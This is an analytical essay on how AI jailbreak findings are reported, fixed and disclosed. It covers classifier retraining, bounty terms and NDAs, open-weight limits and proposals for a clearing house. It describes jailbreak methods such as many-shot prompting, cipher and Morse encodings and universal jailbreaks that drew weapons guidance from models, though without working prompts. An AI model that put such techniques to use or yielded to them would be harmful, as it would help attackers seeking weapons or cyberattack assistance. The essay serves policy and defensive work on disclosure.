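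Reducing the number of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks can take longer than blocking the attack. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it couldn't yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful requests. The update cut the number of biology questions that set off the classifier, and are therefore sent to a less capable model, by about 85%. A developer facing a publication date can likewise block too much before the date and narrow the block afterwards.

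Retraining changes the model's own behavior, so it could remove a weakness more thoroughly than a filter, but some jailbreaks exploit abilities that developers want to keep. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It exploits the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which is part of what makes these models useful. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets assessors raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and a fix will take a long time. In such cases, a filter may be all the developer can offer before publication.

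Closing an account stops one person, who may open a new account, and leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. A stricter approach is to give a dangerous capability only to approved users. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to keep blocking tasks such as writing exploits until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Limiting access protects against jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, as long as the approved users are trustworthy, but security professionals without approval lose a tool they have good reasons to use.

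Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it shows the developer which accounts to close and supplies examples for the classifier. After a report, the provider of a hosted model can also search any logs it keeps for earlier uses of the same jailbreak. The discoverers of Spectre, by contrast, couldn't say whether anyone had abused it.

Checking any of these fixes takes a lot of work because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Google, 2024) says the company's reviewers often can't tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens about once in a hundred tries. If a jailbreak works that rarely, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it work. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 failures in a row.

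A filter that stops 99% of attempts won't by itself stop an attacker who keeps trying, but it forces the attacker to make many failed attempts, which monitoring can detect.

### Does publication help defenders less in AI?

If AI's weaknesses are harder to fix than software's, publishing them should do less good. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made this argument after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Both sides of the GPT-2 debate were borrowing ideas from software disclosure, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought they were borrowing too freely. Their reasoning has five steps:

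1. Publishing a weakness protects people only if an effective remedy exists and defenders can spread it at a reasonable cost.
2. Software usually meets both requirements. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw unaided, so publication gives them less.
3. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that.
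4. Detecting AI-generated material only partly solves the problem. Attackers can train their systems against the detector. Using one on phone calls might also require surveillance, a lot of computing power and some false alarms.
5. Publication may teach attackers more than defenders. Many attackers could apply a published idea but couldn't have come up with it, while the defenders are often large technology companies that could.

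They tentatively concluded that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They also cited a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about research that people could misuse, and it only partly fits jailbreaks. Step 3 fits worst, because a jailbreak exploits a fault in a model, and they considered digital systems the easiest kind to repair at scale. In an appendix on faults in the technology itself, they suggested that researchers could delay publication until someone had solved the problem, which is close to an embargo.

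Fixes are easier to distribute for hosted models than for most software, because an updated classifier applies to all users at once, with no patch gap. The fix also reveals less about the flaw, because outsiders can't compare the classifier before and after the update, the way Claude Mythos Preview compared versions of Firefox's code. They can only notice that an old prompt has stopped working.

Step 4 applies well to jailbreaks because a safety classifier is a kind of detector, and attackers can practise against it, as Davies and colleagues did. The main weakness of a jailbreak fix is therefore that it may be incomplete, whereas with traditional software the main difficulty was getting the fix to users.

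Private reporting changes step 5, because the developer can learn about the jailbreak without attackers learning about it too. Publication can still warn developers the finder didn't think to contact and put pressure on slow ones, but a description without the working prompts may achieve much of that. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that ready-made tools mostly help less capable attackers, who couldn't have built them. Their argument is much stronger against publishing prompts than against disclosing that a jailbreak exists.

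Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Zou and colleagues in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 both partly justified publishing their jailbreaks by saying that others would soon discover them. This argument is reasonable if the others are attackers, whose independent discoveries Shevlane and Dafoe did take into account, but poor if they are researchers waiting for someone else to publish first.

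### Blocking a class from one example

An embargo achieves very little if the developer blocks the reported prompt but attackers get past the filter by rewording it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples.

The researchers used six known strategies, including Skeleton Key and many-shot jailbreaking, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A separate filter checked each request before it reached the model. In the most successful method, the researchers gave another language model one working example of each strategy. They had it summarise how the example worked, then write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. They made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. They then retrained the filter on the results, mixed with harmless queries, and set its threshold to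 keep the refusal rate unchanged.

The retrained filter cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by an average of 99.6%. The researchers also tested variants the filter hadn't seen. For example, they trained it on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested it on Morse code. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Without them, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full set.

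These results are encouraging for embargoes, because the method needs only a working example, and a private report supplies one before attackers have it. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but this may make the method look better than it is. The filter was trained on the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations that supplied the test queries, which the researchers acknowledged probably helped.

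The attacks were also easier to block than a determined opponent's would be, because the researchers had prepared them with known methods. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design around it. The models date from 2024. Blocking a class of attacks quickly is a weaker defence when one answer can cause serious harm, because defenders have to see the first example before they can respond. That example does no damage if the finder is honest, but an attacker who found the jailbreak earlier may already have caused harm with it.

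### Google's objection

Google has been the most sceptical of the large developers about treating jailbreaks like software flaws. In 2024 it gave several reasons for excluding them from its bug bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Reviewers struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, so they can't easily reward the first person to report one. Google also thought a model might have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, which could make it infeasible to prevent them all.

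Google still excluded problems with a model's content when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said a reward programme wasn't "the right format" for these problems and asked people to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found.

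Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by a fix. Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, and Anthropic, which sells some of the best-defended models, also thinks full robustness is "probably impossible". But an embargo only requires the developer to block the reported technique and its obvious variants by a certain date, just as software vendors fix the flaws people report while others remain undiscovered. Anthropic did roughly that in under three weeks.

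The point about a user's own session is weak for the most serious jailbreaks. If someone gets a model to help with a chemical weapon, the victims would be other people. Duplicate reports are a real problem for Google when it pays rewards, but they shouldn't stop a company from accepting reports.

### How hard is the next jailbreak to find?

Fixing a jailbreak and keeping it secret both achieve little if an attacker can find another in ten minutes, but considerably more if that takes weeks of expert work. Defences have made finding another much harder, but the improvement is uneven.

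The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. A few hours is not long for a serious attacker, so fixing one jailbreak in these models had only just begun to slow attackers down.

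*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports stronger results for a later version of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and some of those refusals must have been correct. Strong protection therefore doesn't require blocking many harmless requests, although Fable 5's biology filter blocked many at launch.

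This doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. The following month, Davies and colleagues published an attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, though on systems from 2025.

The difference between developers is now larger than the improvement the Institute measured. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so it doesn't show that either model is safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak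 that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

They also report finding tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If a model has 200 of these and its developer blocks one, attackers still have 199. A long embargo on any one of them would protect almost nobody, and it is more useful for the public to know that the model is easy to jailbreak. Embargoes suit well-defended models better, because their jailbreaks are rare enough, and valuable enough to attackers, that fixing one and keeping it secret both matter.

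*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributes the improvement mainly to effort and investment, not to more capable models. The speaker's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' models and about five hours for others. This counts somewhat against Google's position, because companies that invest more already get much better protection. A complete solution may still require long-term research.

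### Open-weight models

Almost none of this protects an open-weight model after release. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the classifier, and the developer has no accounts to close or logs to read. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* said there had been much less progress against attackers who can change the parameters directly, since they can remove any guardrails.

Delaying publication can protect only future releases. If a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks and needs four to train it against the jailbreak, a six-week embargo lets the model launch with that protection. If the training takes ten weeks, the developer has to postpone the release or distribute copies it can never repair. A report is therefore most valuable shortly before a release. The finder should still set a publication date, because a developer that releases a model every few months could always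 ask to wait for the next one.

Keeping the prompts secret also gives existing copies of an open-weight model only limited protection, because anyone able to retrain the model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. Publishing a jailbreak mostly helps people who can copy a prompt but can't retrain a model, and people attacking services that businesses run on the model. Those businesses can add their own filters. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected were open-weight, and so was the filter. The developer could publish an updated filter during the embargo, but each business would have to install it, so there would again be a patch gap.

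The case for secrecy is stronger when a jailbreak also works on hosted models, as the 2023 attacks by Zou and colleagues did. A finder who has tested a jailbreak only on an open-weight model should try it on the main hosted ones before deciding that there is no fix to wait for.

### A hypothetical jailbreak with four developers

Suppose a finder discovers a universal jailbreak that works on models from four developers and reports it to all of them on the same day. Developer A blocks it in 5 days and developer B in 20. Developer C never replies. Developer D has released its model's weights, so it can't fix the copies people already have.

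C's silence is plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

With a fixed 30-day deadline, the finder publishes everything on day 30, including the prompts. A and B are ready by then, and B has ten days to test its fix against variants. C's model is still vulnerable, and attackers now have working prompts for it.

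Waiting for all four developers to fix the jailbreak means never publishing, because C isn't working on a fix and D can't complete one. A delay with no end date isn't really an embargo, and after day 20 it does little to help A or B.

The finder could instead publish on day 30 without the prompts, saying which models the jailbreak affects, what kinds of harmful request it gets them to answer and who has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly want developers' contracts to let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

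As in the earlier software example, assume that C's model poses 1 unit of danger a week while the jailbreak is secret and 10 units a week once the prompts are public. A description without prompts gives attackers some help, so assume 3 units a week for that. The table shows the total danger from C's model in the 26 weeks after day 30, depending on how C reacts to publication.

| What the finder does on day 30 | C blocks it 2 weeks later | C blocks it 8 weeks later | C never blocks it |
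|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| Publishes without the prompts | 6 | 24 | 78 |
| Keeps waiting | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The figures for waiting are all the same because C has nothing to react to without publication. Publishing everything is better than withholding the prompts only if it makes C act more than about three times as fast. That could happen, since working prompts are harder to ignore, but C already has them and has done nothing.

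If C also ignores the publicity, waiting causes the least harm on these figures. But the figures leave out the chance that someone else publishes the jailbreak, and the benefit of publication to C's business customers, who could then add their own filters or change supplier. With those included, publishing without the prompts on day 30 is the best choice unless the finder has good reason to think C won't respond to anything.

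The result also depends on the description being careful. If it gives a capable attacker enough detail to rebuild the prompts in an afternoon, the 3 units rise to about 10. The AMD engineer's message about the Meltdown patches contained no attack code, but it still helped outsiders find the flaw.

The table leaves out D on the assumption that a jailbreak adds little to what people can already do with D's weights. If D's copies posed more than about a quarter as much danger as C's model, and publication increased both dangers in the same proportion, waiting would be safer over those 26 weeks even if C blocked the jailbreak within four weeks. To check the assumption, the finder would need to know how many people use D's model for harm but can't retrain it, and nobody is likely to have that number.

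Withholding the prompts is clearly better for D's next model than publishing them. If D needs 60 days to train in a defence, the finder can warn the public about C on day 30 without giving attackers a working prompt to try on D's new release.

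## What can an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak do?

The finder in that example knew where to send her reports and could publish after the 30 days. Outside researchers in late 2026 often have neither advantage. The large American developers exclude jailbreaks from their general programmes for reporting security flaws, and the programmes that pay for jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement.

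Suppose an independent researcher with no contacts at any AI company finds a universal jailbreak. It works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and gets them to answer questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks. She wants all five companies to block it, and she wants to publish an account afterwards.

### The security form

A researcher who finds a jailbreak would naturally start with each company's form for reporting security flaws. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how many companies have a way to report flaws and which AI flaws they accept. They took 264 companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, because many companies that advertise AI barely use it. They then searched bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list a security contact,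 and search engines for each company's policy. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The 36% overstates the difficulty for this researcher because the sample includes data science platforms, 68% of which had no channel. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had none. Her problem is that most companies with a form don't accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues put the acceptance rate at 27% for jailbreaks, compared with 90% for attacks that copy a model and 71% for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. These percentages must come from a small number of policies, since so few mention AI. Still, companies seem readiest to accept the AI flaws that most resemble ordinary security breaches, although most of the real-world incidents in the study involved harmful content.

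All five of her companies fit this pattern. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, discrete fix. Anthropic excludes them from its public bug bounty but lets anyone report one by email. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's AI bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google distinguishes, but not content violations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks, although SpaceXAI gives a safety email address.

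Google's alternative is the feedback system inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement. There is a separate form for reporting illegal content, but Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, so a reviewer who sees one flagged answer could easily miss that the same technique works on hundreds of other questions.

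### The bounties and their terms

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one, by invitation only. Two of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now pay for universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary biology bounty ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

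Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two companies' announcements mention only biology. So a jailbreak that helped only with chemical weapons might not qualify for either.

The table shows the terms as they stood between March and August 2026. "No set terms" means the company has no jailbreak programme with rules on that point.

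| Channel | Who may submit | NDA | Telling other vendors | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Unclear | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Allowed | Allowed after agreeing on timing with Anthropic |
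| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | No | Allowed | Probably after Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Google's product feedback | Any user | No | No set terms | No set terms |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | No | No set terms | No set terms |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No | No set terms | No set terms |

When a company has no set terms, a researcher can report a jailbreak without promising silence, but has no assurance of a reply. Barton-Cooper could write publicly about the report that xAI ignored.

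According to He and Gleave, someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. This slightly overstates the problem, because anyone can write to Anthropic's email address. But an email address alone doesn't provide a process with deadlines and a named person to follow up with.

A researcher whose jailbreak defeats both OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology safeguards could in principle earn $85,000, but accepting one company's terms could prevent her from reporting to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Anthropic forbids participants in its biology bounty to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without its express consent. Yet Anthropic's own *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services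 to report it to each of them.

Anthropic would presumably agree if she asked to warn OpenAI, but she would have to wait for its answer before warning the other four companies. If she cares more about a quick fix everywhere than about the money, she should report to all five before signing anything. She might then lose the reward, since Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks and OpenAI's April terms promised the full amount only to the first person who succeeded.

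An outsider who finds a jailbreak has far better options at Anthropic than at Google, but the companies' public safety grades don't reflect such differences. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The risk assessment category covers much more than reporting channels.

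### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic's biology bounty is open only to accepted applicants. They receive free access to a version of its most advanced model with the live classifiers attached, and a set of harmful biology questions. They try to find one technique that gets detailed answers to those questions. Anthropic judges the results at its sole discretion using an internal rubric. Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but very little else.

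Anthropic launched an open cyber programme on the same bounty platform, HackerOne, after the US government shut down Fable 5. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing an NDA, and can send the same report to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two differ because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. Anthropic needed to convince the government that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks, whereas it faced no such pressure over biology. The timing supports this explanation, but the subjects also differ in how much publication helps defenders. Anthropic points out that the security community has long considered responsible publication of software flaws a net benefit, because defenders learn what to fix. No comparable group of defenders could use a detailed answer about making a pathogen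 to patch something.

The two programmes' terms conflict when one jailbreak works for both biology and cybersecurity, as this researcher's does. If she belongs to the biology bounty and reports the jailbreak there, she can't discuss it without Anthropic's consent. If she reports the same prompt only through the cyber programme, she can publish once she and Anthropic agree on the timing.

### An NDA with no end date

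An embargo needs an exact end date, and its members can leave. The bounties' NDAs have neither feature. The difference matters most after a fix. Under an embargo, the finder publishes once the problem is fixed, because the main reason for silence is gone. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty still needs the company's permission to publish after it has blocked the jailbreak, however long she waits. The company also faces no consequences for being slow, because she has given up the ability to publish without permission, which is what put pressure on software vendors. Anthropic itself may publish the data she submits and keep using it indefinitely.

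Anthropic accepts disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities it finds, but notes that its 30- and 45-day limits don't generally apply to reports it receives from outsiders. Jailbreaks may deserve a different timetable from software bugs, since their fixes are more likely to be incomplete. That would be a reason for a longer embargo or for keeping the prompts secret, but it doesn't explain why no part of the finding has a disclosure date.

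Anthropic says the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, and some of the information it covers does need protection. Attackers could use the question set to learn which answers are worth having. Participants sometimes test classifiers that Anthropic hasn't launched yet, so a leak could give attackers a head start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want narrower contracts, accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm.

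All this supports keeping questions, prompts, harmful answers and the inner workings of classifiers secret for a long time, or even permanently. It doesn't support hiding, for example, that somebody broke a model's biology safeguards in May and the developer needed six weeks to respond. After the fix, this information would be of little use to an attacker, but customers and other developers could use it to judge how well the company handles such reports. For this information, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that the NDA does more for the company's reputation than for public safety.

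The contracts may also deter the people they are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, possibly without pay. A commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." People who object are more likely to comment than people who quietly apply, so these reactions don't show how many capable testers stay away. But losing even a few could do harm. Anthropic has warned that someone without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

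### Legal exposure and safe harbour

To confirm that her jailbreak works, the researcher has to make a model produce harmful answers, but developers' usage policies prohibit this. A company could close her account, and she might worry about a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules.

Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the rest. These terms don't necessarily protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Anthropic's public bug bounty has a safe harbour for research that follows its policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks and asks researchers to report them by email instead. A researcher who jailbreaks a model might well be covered, but Anthropic reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith.

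A researcher who sets a strict disclosure deadline is in a less certain legal position. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no limit on how long that may take. To qualify for the safe harbour, reports must also be unconditional and free of threats. Google's Project Zero routinely sets fixed deadlines, but a researcher who announces that she will publish in 30 days whatever happens can't be sure that Anthropic's lawyers won't treat this as a condition or a threat. The company probably wouldn't sue over a polite deadline, but if it did, she wouldn't have Google's lawyers to defend her, as Project Zero does.

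In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed legal protection for people who report AI flaws, along with standard reports and a way to pass them along the supply chain. Their safe harbour would define flaws broadly, so someone who reports a jailbreak would no longer have to wonder whether exclusion from the bounty also removes her legal protection.

Companies can attach conditions that largely prevent criminals from claiming to be researchers when caught. Anthropic already requires researchers to report what they find, do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, and avoid harming anyone. Someone who had spent a month collecting weapons instructions and reported nothing would not meet these conditions.

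A more serious limitation is that a company can make promises only for itself. Our researcher tested five companies' models, so she needs five safe harbours, and none of them binds a public prosecutor. If the evidence includes sexual images of children, real or synthetic, merely possessing it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool they built in response, directs anyone who says a flaw involves such material to the proper authorities instead of the ordinary submission form.

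### Going to CERT/CC or to the public

To design that tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found.

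Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who did know had to duplicate a lot of work. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. The last figure reflects policy more than practice, since companies don't pass reports on by default. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe, and none came from SpaceXAI, where an outside researcher is likely to have the most trouble.

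CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's products, lets her stay anonymous, and can contact all five developers. Of the organisations in the survey, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first. CERT/CC can't make a company fix anything, and it has much less experience with jailbreaks than with software. But it has contacts and vendors recognise its name, so it is probably her best way to reach Google and Meta.

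She could also publish the jailbreak before anyone fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks. If those reports are right, some of the people who copy the prompt from her post would be the ones the safeguards are meant to stop.

A workable plan is for the researcher to email Anthropic and SpaceXAI, submit the jailbreak to OpenAI's public safety bounty as a possible exception, and ask CERT/CC to contact Google and Meta. Each report should propose the same publication date and describe what the jailbreak does. She can hold back the working prompt until someone responsible for security answers, because a general inbox may have many readers. On the proposed date, she can publish an account without the prompt. This plan takes a lot of unpaid work and requires her to know that all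 these channels exist.

### Who could overrule the company?

Even people with good contacts have little influence after they report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

The table compares today's closed bounties with three proposals for changing this.

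| Arrangement | Who sets the publication date | Who judges severity | Who can overrule the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bounty | The vendor, if anyone | The vendor | Nobody |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | No fixed rule | The vendor, then a panel on appeal | An independent panel |
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | The reporter and the recipients | Each recipient | Nobody |
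| Clearing house (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | The clearing house | The clearing house, with outside specialists | The clearing house, on severity and publication |

Cattell and colleagues propose that each developer publish a detailed description of what its model is for and which known problems it doesn't plan to fix. A researcher who finds behaviour that conflicts with this description would submit examples. If the developer rejects them, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the developer for confidential data so that the two sides can settle the dispute privately. If the panel sides with the researcher, the developer would have to start work on the problem. In ordinary software disclosure, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can only go public.

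Cattell and colleagues designed this proposal largely for disputes about bias, in which a developer can argue that the researcher picked unrepresentative examples. A panel should find jailbreaks easier to judge, since it can run the prompt many times and read the answers. Under the proposal, developers would also keep accepted examples and retest them periodically. Retesting would be useful for jailbreaks because a new version of a model may bring back a weakness the developer had already fixed.

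The weak point of Cattell and colleagues' proposal is that developers write the list of exclusions. They could exclude known problems that they don't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. Google, which doubts that anyone can prevent all jailbreaks, could put jailbreaks on its list, and a researcher who appealed would probably lose. The steps from report to appeal also have no publication deadline, so a developer could accept a report and then take as long as it liked.

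A reporter using FLARE-AI fills in 6 to 30 fields, depending on the flaw. The tool then suggests recipients based on the affected models and sends the report to those she selects, so she could reach all five companies and CERT/CC with one report. But each company would still judge it by its own standards, and she would still have to get them to agree on a disclosure date, unless CERT/CC handled that for her.

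Sending a jailbreak report to many recipients is also risky. FLARE-AI's suggested recipients include incident databases, some of which publish reports. Publication helps when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but someone reporting a working biology jailbreak would need to remove those databases from the list. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

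The clearing house would change the most. It would verify reporters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year and grade them against a common public rubric. It would tell every affected developer at once under a time-limited embargo, then help the researcher publish. The researcher would also get credit and a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies would get more reports and fewer embarrassing surprises.

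They also suggest an easier step that any developer could take now, which is to let a researcher who disagrees with its severity grade appeal to an independent expert. The company could still overrule the expert, but only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to count the case in its published statistics. The company would give up very little control, so refusing would be hard to defend. Appeals would help with disputes about severity, but not when a company never answers the researcher.

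### Paying for it and keeping it safe

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating developers to fund the clearing house's rewards. If the developers also paid its staff, they could threaten to leave whenever it graded findings too harshly or refused to move a disclosure date. Public money or a multi-year funding commitment would reduce that danger. The panel that Cattell and colleagues propose has a similar problem, because experts who can judge a biology jailbreak are expensive and many already work for developers.

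Participation is voluntary in all three proposals, and the companies that ignore reports today have the least reason to join. A clearing house could still handle reports about these companies. Like CERT/CC, it wouldn't need a vendor's permission to receive a report, contact the vendor and publish on a set date, though it would need the vendor's cooperation to test a fix or find out how long one will take. A company outside the system would lose its say over the publication date, which might persuade it to join. Fear of creating evidence for lawsuits is a reason to stay out.

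Collecting jailbreaks in one place is also risky. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.1% per party per month, a finding that five developers keep secret for three months has about a 1.5% chance of leaking. Adding a clearing house as a sixth party raises this to about 1.8%, a small increase that is worth accepting to reach everyone at once. But if the clearing house holds 100 findings, the extra risk is a 0.3% chance that all 100 leak together. The clearing house would also be a much more attractive target than any single researcher's laptop, so its leak rate is probably higher than the one assumed here.

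Deleting prompts once developers have them would limit the damage from a leak. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers, and it would have to keep those. At the same leak rate, such a collection would have about an 11% chance of leaking over ten years. It would be safer for the developers to hold the collections and for the clearing house to keep only summaries, dates and cryptographic hashes, as Anthropic does in its public ledger of software flaws.

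FLARE-AI avoids most of this risk because it doesn't store reports centrally. The researcher can download her report and send it herself, or let the tool pass it on. But it also means that nobody at FLARE-AI can remind a company on day 25 that it hasn't answered. She would have to remind all five companies herself unless CERT/CC agreed to take the case.

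## When should governments be told before the public?

A finder can also report to a government. US-CERT learned of Spectre and Meltdown only when the public did, and Congress asked why. In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the public did, two days after the model's release. A day later, it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide.

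### What a government can do with a report

With an ordinary software flaw, governments are told early mainly to help get the patch installed. Governments run systems that attackers want to break into, and they know the hospitals, banks and power companies that will need time to test an update. They can also warn companies that the vendor forgot or never dealt with. An intelligence agency may know that somebody is already exploiting the flaw, which would be a reason to end the embargo early.

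Much of this doesn't carry over to a jailbreak of a hosted model. A power company has nothing to install, because the provider fixes the model for everyone at once. A government could still help test the fix or pass the warning to other developers, but outsiders can do that too. Investigating misuse or ordering the provider to take the model down mostly requires a government. Telling a government early is therefore most useful when criminals are already using a jailbreak or when the developer won't act. In 2025, for example, xAI answered a report about chemical weapons with an automated email. A company that does this would find a regulator harder to ignore.

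One argument against early notice is that it makes leaks more likely. At the leak rate assumed earlier, ten companies have about a 97% chance of keeping a secret for three months. If they also tell 27 national security teams on the first day, the chance falls to about 89%. If they tell those teams only in the last five days, it stays at about 97%. So a vendor can warn governments shortly before publication, when there is a patch to install, at almost no cost in secrecy. (This assumes that a government leaks about as often as a company, which may be unfair to the specialist teams and generous to a cabinet.)

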